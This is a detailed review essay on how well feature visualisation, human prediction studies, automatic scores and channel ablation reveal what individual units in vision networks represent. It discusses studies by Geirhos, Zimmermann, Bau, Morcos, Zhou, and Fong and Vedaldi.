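Freiesleben objects that one computed image may not be representative of a unit. The result depends on the starting image, the exact objective and the random seed. He reproduces three visualisations of the same unit, made with slightly different settings, in which people may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

He also expects viewers to find what they are looking for. The images look strange and ambiguous, which encourages people to pick out familiar objects and ignore the rest. Experiments with adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a network but that people hardly notice, suggest that networks also rely on fine textures. A viewer could easily miss such a texture and report only a cat. An image that drives a unit to its maximum may also reveal little about the unit's ordinary activity.

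Olah and colleagues had tried to guard against some of these problems. They computed images without a learned generator, so that the content came from the unit itself. They also looked at photographs that activated the unit to different degrees, and computed sets of deliberately varied images. In this way they found polysemantic neurons, including some that respond to both cats and cars.

Varied results are therefore not always a fault of the method. If a unit responds to cats, cars and bees, a method that always produced a cat would be worse. The risk is in computing only one image. Olah and colleagues also argue that a feature can be a useful way to think about a network without being a flawless detector. That is reasonable when someone is looking for ideas, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular interpretation is right.

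### Is feature visualisation reliable?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisation can fail completely. They built a unit in Inception V1 that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualisation shows a doughnut. The unit receives signals from a feather neuron and a doughnut neuron. A small added classifier suppresses the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is a computed image.

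The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When the group manipulated every unit in the last layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*. In a ResNet-50, they used another method that needs no classifier. Computed images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the group added units that respond only to activations that large. The visualisations of all 512 channels in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

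Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so these experiments mainly concern auditors inspecting a model they did not train. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified Inception V1. They reasoned that an image computed for the "cat" output should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, the computed images scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

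Some difference is expected in the early layers, which respond to colours and textures that a computed image need not share with a photograph. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects. However, the group tested only images computed for output neurons, whose correct meaning is known. The result may not hold for those computed for a channel in the middle of the network, which is fewer layers away from the pixels.

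Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a user knows which images produce the two extremes. If the user predicts 0.5 for every new image, the error cannot exceed 0.5. No other way of using the two extremes guarantees a smaller maximum error, because another unit could have the same extremes and behave quite differently in between. This limit applies to neural networks in general, and even to functions that only increase. Among the classes of function they studied, full guarantees were possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of a single input.

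The proof is about the worst case, so only experiments can show whether the pictures usually help with networks trained on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis. They recommend combining it with real images.

### Can people predict a channel's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) reports the first controlled test, which used channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With computed reference images, they chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs as references, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs had the advantage in most layers,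 for both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen channels. With only one computed image as a reference, accuracy was 65 ± 5%, again lower than with a photograph.

These results partly answer Freiesleben's objection, because pictures with no information about the channel could not have raised accuracy so far above 50%. They also show that years of work on feature visualisation had produced nothing better than a simple search through existing photographs.

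*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine networks. Seven were convolutional: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and three versions of ResNet-50. The other two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and two were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about one million labelled ones.

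The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network. For each unit, a participant saw nine images with very high activations and nine with very low ones, then chose between two new photographs. At least 63 people per network passed the quality checks, and about 30 people judged each unit. In all, the researchers recorded more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 76,000 of those responses passed every check.

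With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and ConvNeXt and the transformers scored lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the comparison. Computed images again helped less than photographs. They worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful. The group did not compute images for the transformers, because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

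#### Less extreme photographs

These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating ones in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captions, with harder versions. They took the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, and then from the 95th and the 85th. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, even though an image there still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do. With computed reference images, accuracy at that percentile fell almost to the level of guessing.

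The drop suggests that people have only a limited understanding of a unit's overall behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones, which is evidence against the harder photographs being a separate group of images to which the unit responds for another reason. They also found that units that people understood well in the easy task did not necessarily stay easy to understand. A convincing set of top images is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can predict the rest of a channel's behaviour.

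#### Correct answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants can answer correctly by working out what a unit does not respond to, which is another reason to distrust the 80% figure. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, a participant can guess the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

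To measure the effect, the group repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so ResNet-50 appeared easier to interpret. However, the transformer's score was about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

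Both networks still show a clear effect after the correction, so people do learn something from the pictures. But small differences between networks in this kind of test mean little unless someone has measured each network's baseline.

### Automatic scores

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with human participants would cost about $25,000, and they released their data so that others could develop automatic scores.

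Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used these data to check their interpretability index, which is the average similarity between the five images that most activate a unit. If a unit responds to one thing, these images should look alike. Klindt and colleagues mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in another trained network.

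The researchers checked LPIPS on the same questions they had given people. For each question, a program used LPIPS to choose the new photograph most similar to one of the nine strongly activating images. The researchers then compared its choices with the participants' on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was weaker for later layers. This is modest support for the index, and it doesn't cover the layers where one would expect to find channels for objects.

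Klindt and colleagues studied an early layer with 256 channels in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They averaged each channel over all positions and compared the channels with directions found by K-means, an algorithm that groups images with similar activation patterns and uses the centre of each group as a direction. The K-means directions had a higher average index than the channels, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 directions. They also did better than directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few directions in a large learned set.

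The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* compared channels only with random directions, so a comparison with directions fitted to the data adds something new. But k-means groups images whose activations are similar across all 256 channels, while the top images for one channel need to be similar only in that channel. It's therefore not surprising that the images in a cluster look more alike, and the result should be read with caution. No person judged the learned directions. The advantage was largest when the group measured similarity by colour alone and smallest when they used the class of the object.

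Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel published an automatic version of the human test in 2024, and that its results correlate with those of people. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, whether the images have several distinct meanings, and how similar two units are. User studies in the paper compared all three measures with human perception.

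### Pointing and describing

For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. All six models they studied were vision transformers. Two had trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The units were directions that sparse autoencoders had found in a late layer of each model, rather than single neurons.

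Participants saw a computed image, nine photographs that strongly activated the unit, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. In one task, they clicked where they expected the unit to be active in a new photograph. Clicking a spot with average activation scored 50, and clicking the most active spot scored 100. In the other, they described the unit in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study used a version of CLIP to measure how well the description fitted the most active parts of the photographs, with a chance level of 0.19, and a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

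| Model | Training | Clicking | Fit of description | Agreement between people | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images only | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

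All four foundation models scored lower in both tasks than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained with labels. DINOv2 is an example of the bias Freiesleben warned about. People were more confident about its units than about any others, yet they did worst at clicking the right place and agreed least about what the units meant.

Colin and colleagues tested only six models, too few to support their conclusion that a model's performance on other tasks does not predict how interpretable it is. In a sample that small, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and the correlation between segmentation performance and the fit of descriptions was −0.77. There could be a real trade-off that the study was too small to detect.

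The clearest pattern was that models whose units were active in small, compact areas scored higher. The correlation was 0.91 for clicking and 0.99 for the fit of descriptions. A compact area gives people something definite to point at, which may explain the correlation for clicking but less easily the one for descriptions. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units, most of them in convolutional networks, and found no reliable relationship. Compactness may therefore help explain differences between transformers but not predict which channels of a convolutional network people will understand.

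### Do larger networks have more selective neurons?

The nine-network comparison found no sign that units in larger networks are easier to interpret, even though larger networks have more room to give each feature its own unit. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an average over all units can hide two opposite trends. The paper covers only language and image transformers. In the image transformers, each neuron applies the same weights to every patch of an image, so it corresponds to a whole channel in a convolutional network.

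Researchers looked for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in independently trained models. They ran the same inputs through two models and matched two neurons if each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches grew with the number of neurons $N$ roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls by about 60%. Untrained models had very few matches and no such trend.

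To measure selectivity in vision models, the group showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether they shared a single visual feature. They did this for five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of other neurons at each model size. As the models grew, the share of neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose among the Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. A different measure, based on how strongly a neuron's output weights favour a few words, gave a similar split in language models.

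Dravid and colleagues explain the split as competition for a limited number of neurons. In their model, the feature with importance rank $r$ has a value $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron carries that feature. The network then solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

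where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. In the solution, the most important features get clean neurons of their own, and the number of such features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The remaining features share neurons. Since the model leaves $\beta$ open, it can fit any exponent below 1, so the growth in the number of Rosetta neurons is weak evidence for it. It also implies that the clean neurons become cleaner as the network grows while the rest stay mixed, which is closer to a real test.

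If the same split occurs in convolutional networks, it could explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from size, because a random sample of units would consist mostly of the less selective kind. But the two studies hardly overlap in model size. Dravid and colleagues used vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, while the largest network in the earlier comparison had 89 million. The newer study also used a model to judge each neuron by its top 20 images. Even with a unit's most and least activating images as references, people were much less accurate on slightly less extreme photographs, so a neuron that seems monosemantic in its top 20 images may still respond to other things at lower activations.

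## Removing channels from a network

Researchers test the second of Freiesleben's two conditions, that the network uses the channel, by switching the channel off and recording which predictions change, a method called ablation. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out that neuroscientists do something similar when they compare intact and damaged nervous systems. An artificial network allows a cleaner experiment because a researcher can switch off one channel out of 512, run a thousand photographs, then switch it back on and run the same photographs again.

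Researchers usually remove a channel by setting its activations to zero at every position. The next layer's weights for that channel then multiply zeros, so the channel adds nothing to that layer's sums.

Researchers normally leave the other weights unchanged when they remove channels. This is necessary to find out what the network currently depends on, because retraining shows what it could learn to do without. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes and colleagues (2019) removed about 80% of the filters in a network's most important layers, and further training brought its performance back to within 4 percentage points of the original.

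### Snow and ski resorts

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first labelled the 512 channels of its conv5_3 layer with the newer version of Network Dissection, which uses a segmentation program, and set the threshold at the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. The channels matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

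Channel 150 detected airplanes better than one would expect from its IoU of only 0.09 with "airplane". On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, a simple threshold on the channel's highest activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

For each scene class, the group then removed each channel on its own and ranked the channels by how much accuracy on that class fell. They tested the class against all the others combined, giving equal weight to images in the class and images outside it, so chance was again 50%. A network that never answered "ski resort" would also score 50%, because it would be wrong about every ski resort and right about everything else. They ranked the channels using training images and measured the accuracies below on separate validation images.

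The four channels that mattered most for "ski resort" were ones that Network Dissection had matched with snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given in the text |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

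These figures are the accuracies that remained after the channels were removed. Summaries of ablation experiments often don't distinguish clearly between the remaining accuracy and the size of the drop. Removing the 20 most important channels lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, to 53.5%. Removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.7 points, to 77.7%.

In their lecture notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) report that removing the snow channel alone lowered accuracy by "9-10%". This could mean percentage points, which would put accuracy at about 72%, or a share of the original accuracy, which would put it at about 74%.

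Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the intact network is 31.4 points better than chance at recognising ski resorts. Removing its top four channels reduces that margin to 14.0 points, and removing its top 20 reduces it to 3.5. Keeping *only* the top 20 leaves a margin of 27.7 points. These 20 channels are therefore nearly enough for the task, and the other 492 can't replace them. On average across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on it to 53.0%, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by 3.6 points.

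Other classes share the 20 channels used for "ski resort". Each of the 365 classes has a list of 20 channels drawn from only 512, so a channel appears on about 14 lists on average. Removing the 20 channels also harms other classes. Because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, a fall of 0.7 points means a total loss of about 256 points, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them.

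One would expect a snow channel to be shared in this way, since it should help with every snowy scene. Bau and colleagues found that the channels with the highest IoU mattered to many classes, while channels that mattered to one class or none matched concepts less well.

The experiment supports labels such as "snow" mainly because the top four channels match things one would look for in a picture of a ski resort. Choosing channels by the damage their removal does more or less guarantees the damage, but it doesn't guarantee this match. The test can't measure directly whether the network has lost the concept of snow, because the network has an output for "ski resort" but none for "snow". Removing a channel for bright white slopes might do the same damage.

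The group also used adversarial examples, which test the network without damaging it. They altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the classifier called it a bedroom. The channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the original class and the false one. This is good evidence that ablation had found the channels the network uses. It also casts some doubt on the labels, because the "bed" channel responded to faint noise on a ski slope as well as to beds.

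### Trees and churches

A classifier takes in an image and produces a label. Bau and colleagues also studied an image generator, which takes in random numbers and produces an image. A channel in the generator that matches trees may be helping to draw them, since it is active before there is a picture to detect them in. If so, removing the channel should remove trees from the picture.

The generator was trained on photographs of church exteriors. The researchers scored the 512 channels of its fourth layer by how well their active regions matched trees in the generated images. Removing the 20 best matches reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 generated images. Buildings stayed as they were. Where a tree had stood in front of a wall, the new image showed the wall and its windows.

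This is a better test of labels than the ski-resort experiment because the researchers chose the channels for their match with trees before knowing what removing them would damage. The resulting damage was to trees, but nearly half of the tree area survived, so other channels must also contribute to drawing them.

Another generator, trained on kitchens, had a channel that matched parts of windows. A threshold on its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether an image would contain a large window. The generator often produced windows while this channel was inactive, which suggests that other channels can produce them too.

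The group also did the reverse of ablation in the church generator, forcing the 20 channels that best matched doors to a high activation at one position. If the position was on a building, a door usually appeared there, and its size and style suited the building. On a tree or in the sky, the same activations almost never produced a door.

### Do selective channels matter more?

Two years earlier, a group at DeepMind had reached a much less encouraging result. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the channels that respond to one class more than to others are the ones the network needs. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

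$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A channel that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that is equally active for every class scores 0.

Researchers removed units one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose, a measure of error that accounts for the network's confidence. In a small fully connected network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the rise in loss (the rank correlation was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this relationship came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained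 on ImageNet, removing selective channels was no more harmful than removing others. The researchers concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network could be misleading.

But the index measures selectivity for *classes*, and Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features. The two can differ greatly. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A channel that responded equally to all six animals and never to a vehicle would be a perfect animal detector, but its average over the other five animals and the four vehicles would be 5/9 of its maximum, so its index would be only 0.29. A network could depend heavily on such a channel, and in the study that dependence would count as evidence against selectivity.

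Later work on other kinds of selectivity supports this. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing channels selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

Other results of the DeepMind study are harder to dismiss. As the researchers removed units, networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Heavy dependence on single channels may therefore be a sign that a network has learned badly. If so, a network in which removing one channel wiped out one concept would be easy to interpret but might not classify images very well.

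### Overall accuracy hides damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, thought that the DeepMind group had hidden the interesting effects by averaging over classes. In an AlexNet trained on the same 365 scenes, they removed a conv5 channel that responded to beds. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23% and on "bedroom" by 15%. A 23-point fall in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points.

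Removing a channel for waterfalls had the largest effect. It lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50% and also lowered accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the conv5 channels, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%.

Removing channels with higher class selectivity tended to reduce overall accuracy less, in line with the DeepMind result, but to do more harm to the worst-hit class. Removing channels with higher IoU with a concept also tended to do more harm to the worst-hit class, though this relationship was weaker than the one for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a channel for a concept contributes to many classes, which fits the later finding about VGG-16.

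There is an obvious worry about this method. If one looks at 365 classes and reports only the worst, some class will always look badly damaged, just by chance. The researchers had a suitable control, because they repeated the test with random directions. Removing a direction $q$ of length 1 from the activations $f$ at a position means subtracting the part of $f$ that lies along it:

$$f' = f - (q \cdot f)\, q$$

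If $q$ is the axis of a single channel, this sets that channel to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If $q$ is a random direction, it changes every channel a little. The researchers measured the damage to the worst-affected class for random directions too, so chance could inflate both results in the same way. Random directions still did less damage to single classes than channels did, in both AlexNet and ResNet-18.

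Another test of the labels is whether they predict which class will suffer most when a channel is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different starting weights. They used the channels of three networks to fit a simple classifier that predicted the worst-hit class from a channel's IoU with each labelled concept. On the channels of the other two networks, it was right 38.67% of the time. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, and always naming the class that suffers most often would do somewhat better. This evidence is more systematic than the ski resort, which is a single well-chosen example. It shows that the labels carry information about what channels do, although the classifier was wrong more often than right.

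### Why removing one channel may change nothing

Suppose four channels each add 1 to the score for the correct class, and the highest-scoring other class has a score of 2.5. The network outputs the class with the higher score. The last column of the table gives the probability of the correct class, calculated with the usual formula for two classes, $1/(1+e^{-(s-2.5)})$, where $s$ is the correct class's score.

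| Channels removed | Score of correct class | Score of rival | Answer | Probability of correct class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2.5 | correct | 0.82 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | correct | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | wrong | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | wrong | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | wrong | 0.08 |

The whole score comes from the four channels, and removing any two of them flips the answer. Removing only one never changes it, so someone who tests the channels one at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them matters. If removing a single channel has no effect, that shows only that the rest of the network can still reach the same answer on the images tested.

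Measuring probabilities or the loss would catch this case, because the first removal lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.62, but it wouldn't catch every case. If the next layer responds only to the strongest of the four channels, and all four are equally active, neither the probabilities nor the loss will change until all four are removed.

Real networks do contain such backups. Meyes and colleagues found that several units can represent the same feature, and that this made their network more robust to damage. Morcos and colleagues describe how dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, can lead a network to store the same information in several places, which protects it when units are missing. They trained fully connected networks with dropout on shuffled labels, then removed units. Accuracy barely changed until the share removed reached about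 the share that dropout had switched off during training, then fell quickly.

Zhou and colleagues removed groups of conv5 channels from AlexNet, one channel at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after they removed five channels and by more than 40% after ten. Removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

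Redundancy could also have distorted the ski-resort ranking, which orders channels by the effect of removing each one alone. Four channels that were perfect backups for one another would all rank near the bottom, even if the network needed one of them. Removing the bottom 492 channels together would have exposed any such group, but when the researchers did this, accuracy on ski resorts fell by only 3.7 points.

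Ablating channels in a trained network cannot show that the network had to learn selective channels. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, makes this point and recommends instead changing how selective the channels become during training.

### What counts as "off"?

Setting a channel to zero is meant to remove information, but it can also give the later layers an input they never received in training. For example, a channel whose activation is between 4.9 and 5.1 on every image carries almost no information about what is in the picture, and the biases of the next layer have adjusted to a value of about 5. Setting the channel to zero shifts every sum that uses it by about 5 times the weight. The predictions may collapse, making the channel look essential, even though setting it to its average of 5 would have changed almost nothing.

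Setting a channel to its average isn't always safer than setting it to zero. A channel for snow might be at 0 on 95 images out of 100 and at 10 on the other five. Zero is then its normal value when there is no snow, whereas its average of 0.5 never occurs and would signal a faint trace of snow in every image. Morcos and colleagues found that setting channels to their averages did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than setting them to zero, which would make sense if many of the channels were like this one. They therefore used zero in their experiments.

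Even when zero is a normal value for a channel, setting it to zero may create an unusual combination with the other channels' activations. Turning off the snow channel for a photograph of a ski resort leaves the channels for mountains and white texture fully active, and perhaps no training image produced that pattern. Some of the damage could come from this combination rather than from the loss of "snow". Copying the channel's activations from a photograph without snow would keep them realistic but wouldn't solve this problem.

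The risk should grow with the number of channels removed. When Bau and colleagues set 492 of 512 channels to zero, the later layers received very abnormal input, so the fall in accuracy to 2.1% over all classes may overstate what those channels contribute. The 77.7% accuracy on ski resorts is more convincing because the network achieved it despite this disruption.

### Do single channels represent concepts?

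Freiesleben concludes that networks can learn human concepts but probably do not represent them in individual units. He bases this partly on 2018 experiments by Zhou and colleagues. By his reading, removing a unit has little effect on overall accuracy but lowers accuracy on a class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 "airplane" channels Network Dissection found in a ResNet would probably barely affect the network's ability to detect airplanes.

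Nobody in these studies tested that inference, and it looks doubtful. If channels are redundant, removing any one of them would have little effect, so single removals can't predict the effect of removing 37 at once. Removing ten channels from AlexNet cut its accuracy on a class by more than 40%, and removing 20 from VGG-16 brought it close to chance. The researchers chose those channels for the damage their removal did, so removing 37 chosen by label might do less. In the church generator, however, they did choose channels by label, and 20 accounted for more than half of the trees. Freiesleben does not cite the 2020 paper, though he praises the group's earlier work on generators and expects such networks to represent concepts better than classifiers do.

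Freiesleben's conclusion is better supported for *individual* channels, but how well depends on which of his standards one applies. His definition says that removing a part must take away *or change* the role of the concept. The bed channel passes that test, since removing it hurts the recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels in particular, and the snow channel probably does too. At the end of his paper he applies a stricter standard, asking for a network in which removing such a unit "destroys" the role. The snow channel doesn't meet this standard, since removing it eliminated only about a third of the network's advantage over chance on ski resorts. The waterfall channel comes closest, and because "waterfall" is also one of the network's outputs, the test measures that concept directly. On the stricter standard, the experiments support Freiesleben about single channels and count against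 extending his conclusion to small groups of them.

Duede (2023) raises a more general doubt in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, which distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activity represents something if it does a certain job in the system, and Duede takes it as obvious that neural networks have such representations. In the relational sense, parts of a model stand for parts of the world. Most terms of a linear regression do this, since each variable stands for something measured. A lattice gas model, which moves imaginary particles around a grid, can reproduce the flow of a fluid even though its points and rules do not correspond to the details of any real fluid.

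Duede argues that deep networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but we have no good reason to believe the units in between stand for separate aspects of it. One argument is that if the network distributes everything it represents over all its units, changing one weight alters what every unit contributes. Adding a layer or retraining the network would do the same, so the meaning of a unit would be an accident of training.

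The ablation results are hard to reconcile with that argument, at least for the networks in these studies. If every channel took part equally in representing everything, VGG-16 could not have recognised ski resorts almost as well after losing 492 of its 512 channels. Retraining changes which channel does what, but the link between a channel's label and its effect is more stable. The classifier trained on three AlexNets to predict the worst-hit class also worked, up to a point, on two others.

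Other results support Duede. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the conv5 channels of AlexNet during training, no single channel mattered nearly as much to any one class, and far fewer channels counted as interpretable under Network Dissection, yet accuracy was only 2% lower. Whether channels stand for separate things therefore depends on how the network was trained, so one can't assume that they do in an untested network.

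Duede could also accept the tree experiment as evidence of function without granting that the channels stand for trees. The door experiment somewhat supports this reply. The same 20 channels, at the same activation, produce a door on a wall but nothing in the sky, so their effect depends on the activity of the channels around them.

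## Combining channels that fire together

In the ablation experiments, removing ten or twenty channels together hurt the network's performance on a class far more than removing one, which suggests that a group of channels may represent a concept together. The researchers chose the channels for each group by their labels or by how much damage removing each one did. Others have used activations to find groups, either by fitting a weighted combination of channels to a labelled concept or by searching for channels that are active in the same places.

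### One combination for each concept

The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 channels, while Broden has 1,197 labelled concepts, so a network that distinguished most of these concepts could not have a separate channel for each one in that layer. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used a similar counting argument to justify studying channels in combination. Their method, also called Net2Vec, adds the comparison with fitted directions that the rotation experiment lacked.

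To find the pixels that show a concept, Net2Vec keeps Network Dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each channel. It then adds up the weights of the channels that are above their thresholds at a position:

$$M(i,j) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[a_k(i,j) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The position counts as part of the concept if $M$ is above ½, which happens when the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a snout channel, 1 for a fur channel and −1.5 for a carpet channel. If only the fur channel is active, the sum is 1 and the position counts as dog. On a shaggy rug, where the fur and carpet channels are both active, the sum is −0.5 and the position doesn't count as dog.

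For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, Fong and Vedaldi learned a set of weights for combining channels and also chose the best single channel. They used training images for both and scored the results on other images. In a separate classification task, they used a weighted combination to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in an image. Its inputs were each channel's average activation, without a threshold.

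Combinations had an IoU about two to four times that of the best single channel in networks trained with labels, and five to six times in self-supervised networks. Network Dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, and this result suggests that some of the missing information was present but spread over several channels. The table gives the share of concepts in AlexNet for which the combination did at least as well as the best channel.

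| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marking pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying images | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A single channel is a combination in which every other weight is zero, so a perfectly fitted combination would do at least as well as any single channel on the training images. The cases where the combination did worse are therefore mostly failures of fitting. Fong and Vedaldi traced them to concepts with few training images, usually between 10 and 100, and to objects that covered less than 1% of an image.

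Part of the gain in marking pixels probably comes from the threshold. A single channel can cover only 0.5% of positions, whereas sixteen channels can cover up to sixteen times as much. A fairer comparison would also fit the single channel's threshold to each concept. But the threshold can't explain the classification results, because classification doesn't use one. In that task, the combination did at least as well as a single channel for 88.1% of concepts in conv5.

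The pixel task was also easier than it sounds, because Net2Vec trained and scored each combination only on images that contain the concept. A combination for "dog" that also covered cats would lose points for this only in images containing both animals.

### How many channels does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi kept only the channels with the largest weights, positive or negative, and refitted the weights. In conv5, the scores for marking pixels peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classifying images, scenes needed about 15 channels and most other categories levelled off by 50. Later work still uses the figure of 16 for objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, includes a 16-channel version of Net2Vec among its baselines.

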